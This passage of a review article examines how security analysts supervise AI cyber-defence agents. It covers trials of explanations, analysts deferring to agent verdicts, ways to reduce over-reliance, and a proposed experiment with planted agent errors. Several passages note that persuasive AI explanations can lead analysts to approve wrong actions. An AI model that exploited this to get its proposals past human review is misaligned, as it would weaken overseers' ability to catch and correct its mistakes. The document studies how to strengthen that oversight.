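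Deferring may even have been sensible. Each queue held 19 emails that the agent rightly called harmless, and seeing its verdicts helped analysts clear about four more of them. It also made them miss 0.29 more attacks per queue. This trade is worthwhile unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The trial gave four points for identifying an attack and one for clearing a harmless email, so analysts gained more points by deferring than they lost. On a real network, a missed attack can easily be worse than 14 false alarms, in which case analysts should defer less.

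The trial's headline results favour the agent. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, and the F1 score rose by 77%. Both figures assume that analysts review only emails the agent calls malicious and that the agent's other verdicts stand. About 83% of the gain in speed came from this shorter queue, and the remaining 17% from the verdicts and reasons. (Bono works for Microsoft, whose product this is.)

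### Studies that favour explanations

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
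| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The style of explanation clearly mattered, and the best one took less than a second longer than showing confidence alone. But nobody judged alerts without any explanation, so the study cannot show that explanations are better than a verdict alone. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also does not report accuracy separately for alerts where the AI was wrong. The higher scores could therefore mean that people agreed more often with good advice, as in the drone experiment. Novices tended to accept written reasons uncritically.

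*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that picks out relevant information about an alert and shows the evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending an answer. In a test with 13 people who were not security analysts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. This is encouraging because the participants had no verdict to copy, though the group was small. A defensive agent could similarly show its evidence before its proposed action.

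*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) found no clear benefit to network defence from showing people a model's forecasts of where an attacker might go. In the study, 80 software and IT workers defended a simulated six-node network against a learning attacker for 40 rounds, and half of them saw the forecasts. That half protected 85.9% of the data by value, compared with 85.3% for the others, a difference that could be chance. The game left little room to show a benefit, because the attacker could take at most one node per round. If the nodes were equally valuable, even the worst defence would have protected 83%. The study could also reliably detect only fairly large effects. People with forecasts finished faster, but the researchers could not tell whether they judged more efficiently or simply followed the numbers.

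### What happens in working security centres

Analysts may not read explanations. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot that added feature attributions to a malware classifier 11 analysts already used. Over 79 days before and after the change, the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 for further investigation. They opened an older explanation tool in two of the nine cases before the change and the new one in two of the eight afterwards. Their decisions did not become more accurate, but there were too few cases to detect a modest improvement.

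The explanations were in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training. The analysts could also decide faster in other ways, such as by looking at the suspicious file itself. The people who maintained the classifier were more interested in the explanations, because they needed to find its mistakes.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues had more success with an assistant based on a language model, described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security centre for about 14 months and built the assistant around the staff's existing routine. It gathers evidence from the same systems analysts use, adds screenshots, and drafts a report in the usual format. During four months of voluntary use, analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. The researchers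 credit this mostly to how easily analysts could verify the results. But analysts who had stopped checking the reports would also have reused them, so reuse does not prove that the reports were correct.

Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from how easy the explanations were to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem alone. An analyst can confirm in seconds that a server contacted a decoy at 2:58 a.m., but she would have to run the policy again to check that the process alert contributed 50 percentage points to the decision. Even if that figure is correct, she can't tell from it whether the process was malicious.

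Analysts' stated preferences are weaker evidence about whether explanations improve supervision. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security staff and interviewed 24, and found them willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. This is a good reason to expect explanations to increase adoption, but it also means a persuasive explanation could do harm by leading analysts to accept wrong output.

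### Four remedies

An interface can make analysts commit to an answer before it shows the agent's proposal. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But everyone in the drone experiment gave a judgement first, and those who saw explanations still abandoned most of their correct judgements when the classifier was wrong. An early judgement may help, but it is clearly not enough if people can change it without giving a reason. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and require operators to match the AI's claim to specific evidence before confirming a countermeasure.

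Either step takes time, and the analyst in the earlier example of a five-minute attack had only about 80 seconds. The ContextBuddy paper also warns that such measures can lead experienced analysts to rely on the AI too little.

**Showing uncertainty.** A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 proposals marked "80%" turn out to be right. Aref and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a confidence display helped people when the AI was well calibrated and hurt them when it was not. A defender trained in a simulator could easily be miscalibrated. In the earlier example, a defender trained with a good alarm would show a 27% chance of compromise on a network where a weaker alarm made the true figure about 6%. Nobody has tested whether C-MADF's ETS helps people decide.

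**Limiting escalations.** If a proper check takes ten minutes, an analyst can review 48 proposals in eight hours. If she is sent 200, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. The Microsoft trial is good evidence for shortening the queue, but the cases removed from it would go unreviewed. At the error rate Bono simulated, 50 of every 1,000 emails the agent called harmless would be attacks. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of such attacks, so skipping the review would let through another 27. The owner of a network defender would have to decide whether unreviewed proposals go ahead or wait, and either choice gives up some of the control that approval was supposed to provide.

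**Making actions reversible.** Banstola and colleagues gave their assistant only tools that read information, so a bad investigation wastes time but changes nothing on the network. A defender has to change things, but it could isolate a machine for 15 minutes and reconnect it unless an analyst extends the isolation. If this reduced the penalty for a mistaken isolation from 10 points to 1, and isolating a compromised machine prevented 100 points of damage, isolation would be worthwhile above a 1% chance of compromise instead of 10%. But an intruder who learned the rule could wait out the 15 minutes, and a time limit can't recover the unsaved work that a Restore deletes. None of these studies tested reversible actions with people supervising a defender, although this remedy depends least on an analyst spotting a mistake in advance.

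### The missing experiment

A NATO exercise in 2022 came close to testing whether explanations make people better supervisors. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which six teams each looked after a simulated power grid, and three of them, chosen at random, were given a prototype defence agent. Argonne, the US national laboratory where Blakely worked, reported that all six kept their grids online. With so few teams and no failures, that result cannot show whether the agent helped, and the trial did not compare different explanations.

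A better experiment would have security analysts supervise a defender during a live simulated attack. The software partly exists. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024) describes a game in which people defend the same CAGE scenario as a simulated agent, and Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023), in *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, studied people playing against scripted attackers. Researchers would need to:

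1. Randomly assign analysts to see the defender's proposals alone, with evidence, or with evidence and a written reason. A further group of runs would have no supervisor.
2. Plant known errors, including needless isolations and intrusions that the defender overlooks, each with a plausible explanation. The errors should be rare enough that analysts don't expect one every few minutes.
3. Hold each analyst's orders until the defender is free, so that the simulator does not silently discard them as CAGE 4 does.
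4. Record how many wrong actions analysts stop, how many right actions they delay or block, and how long it takes to contain the intruder.

The experiment needs all three measures because they can point in different directions. Suppose a defender proposes 80 right actions and 20 wrong ones, and each wrong action that goes ahead costs 10 points. Without explanations, analysts stop ten wrong actions and seriously delay 16 right ones. With explanations, they stop only six but delay four. If a delay costs 5 points, the total loss is

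without explanations: 10 × 10 + 16 × 5 = 180

with explanations: 14 × 10 + 4 × 5 = 160

With no supervisor, all 20 wrong actions go ahead and the loss is 200. Explanations are the best choice here even though analysts catch fewer mistakes with them. If a delay costs only 2 points, the loss is 132 without explanations and 148 with them, so proposals without explanations are better. If a delay costs 20 points, the loss is 420 without explanations and 220 with them, so the defender does best with no supervisor, where the loss is still 200.

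Aref and colleagues estimate that such an experiment would need around 175 people in each group to reliably detect a small effect, about a third of a standard deviation. Bono recruited fewer analysts than that for the whole Microsoft trial.
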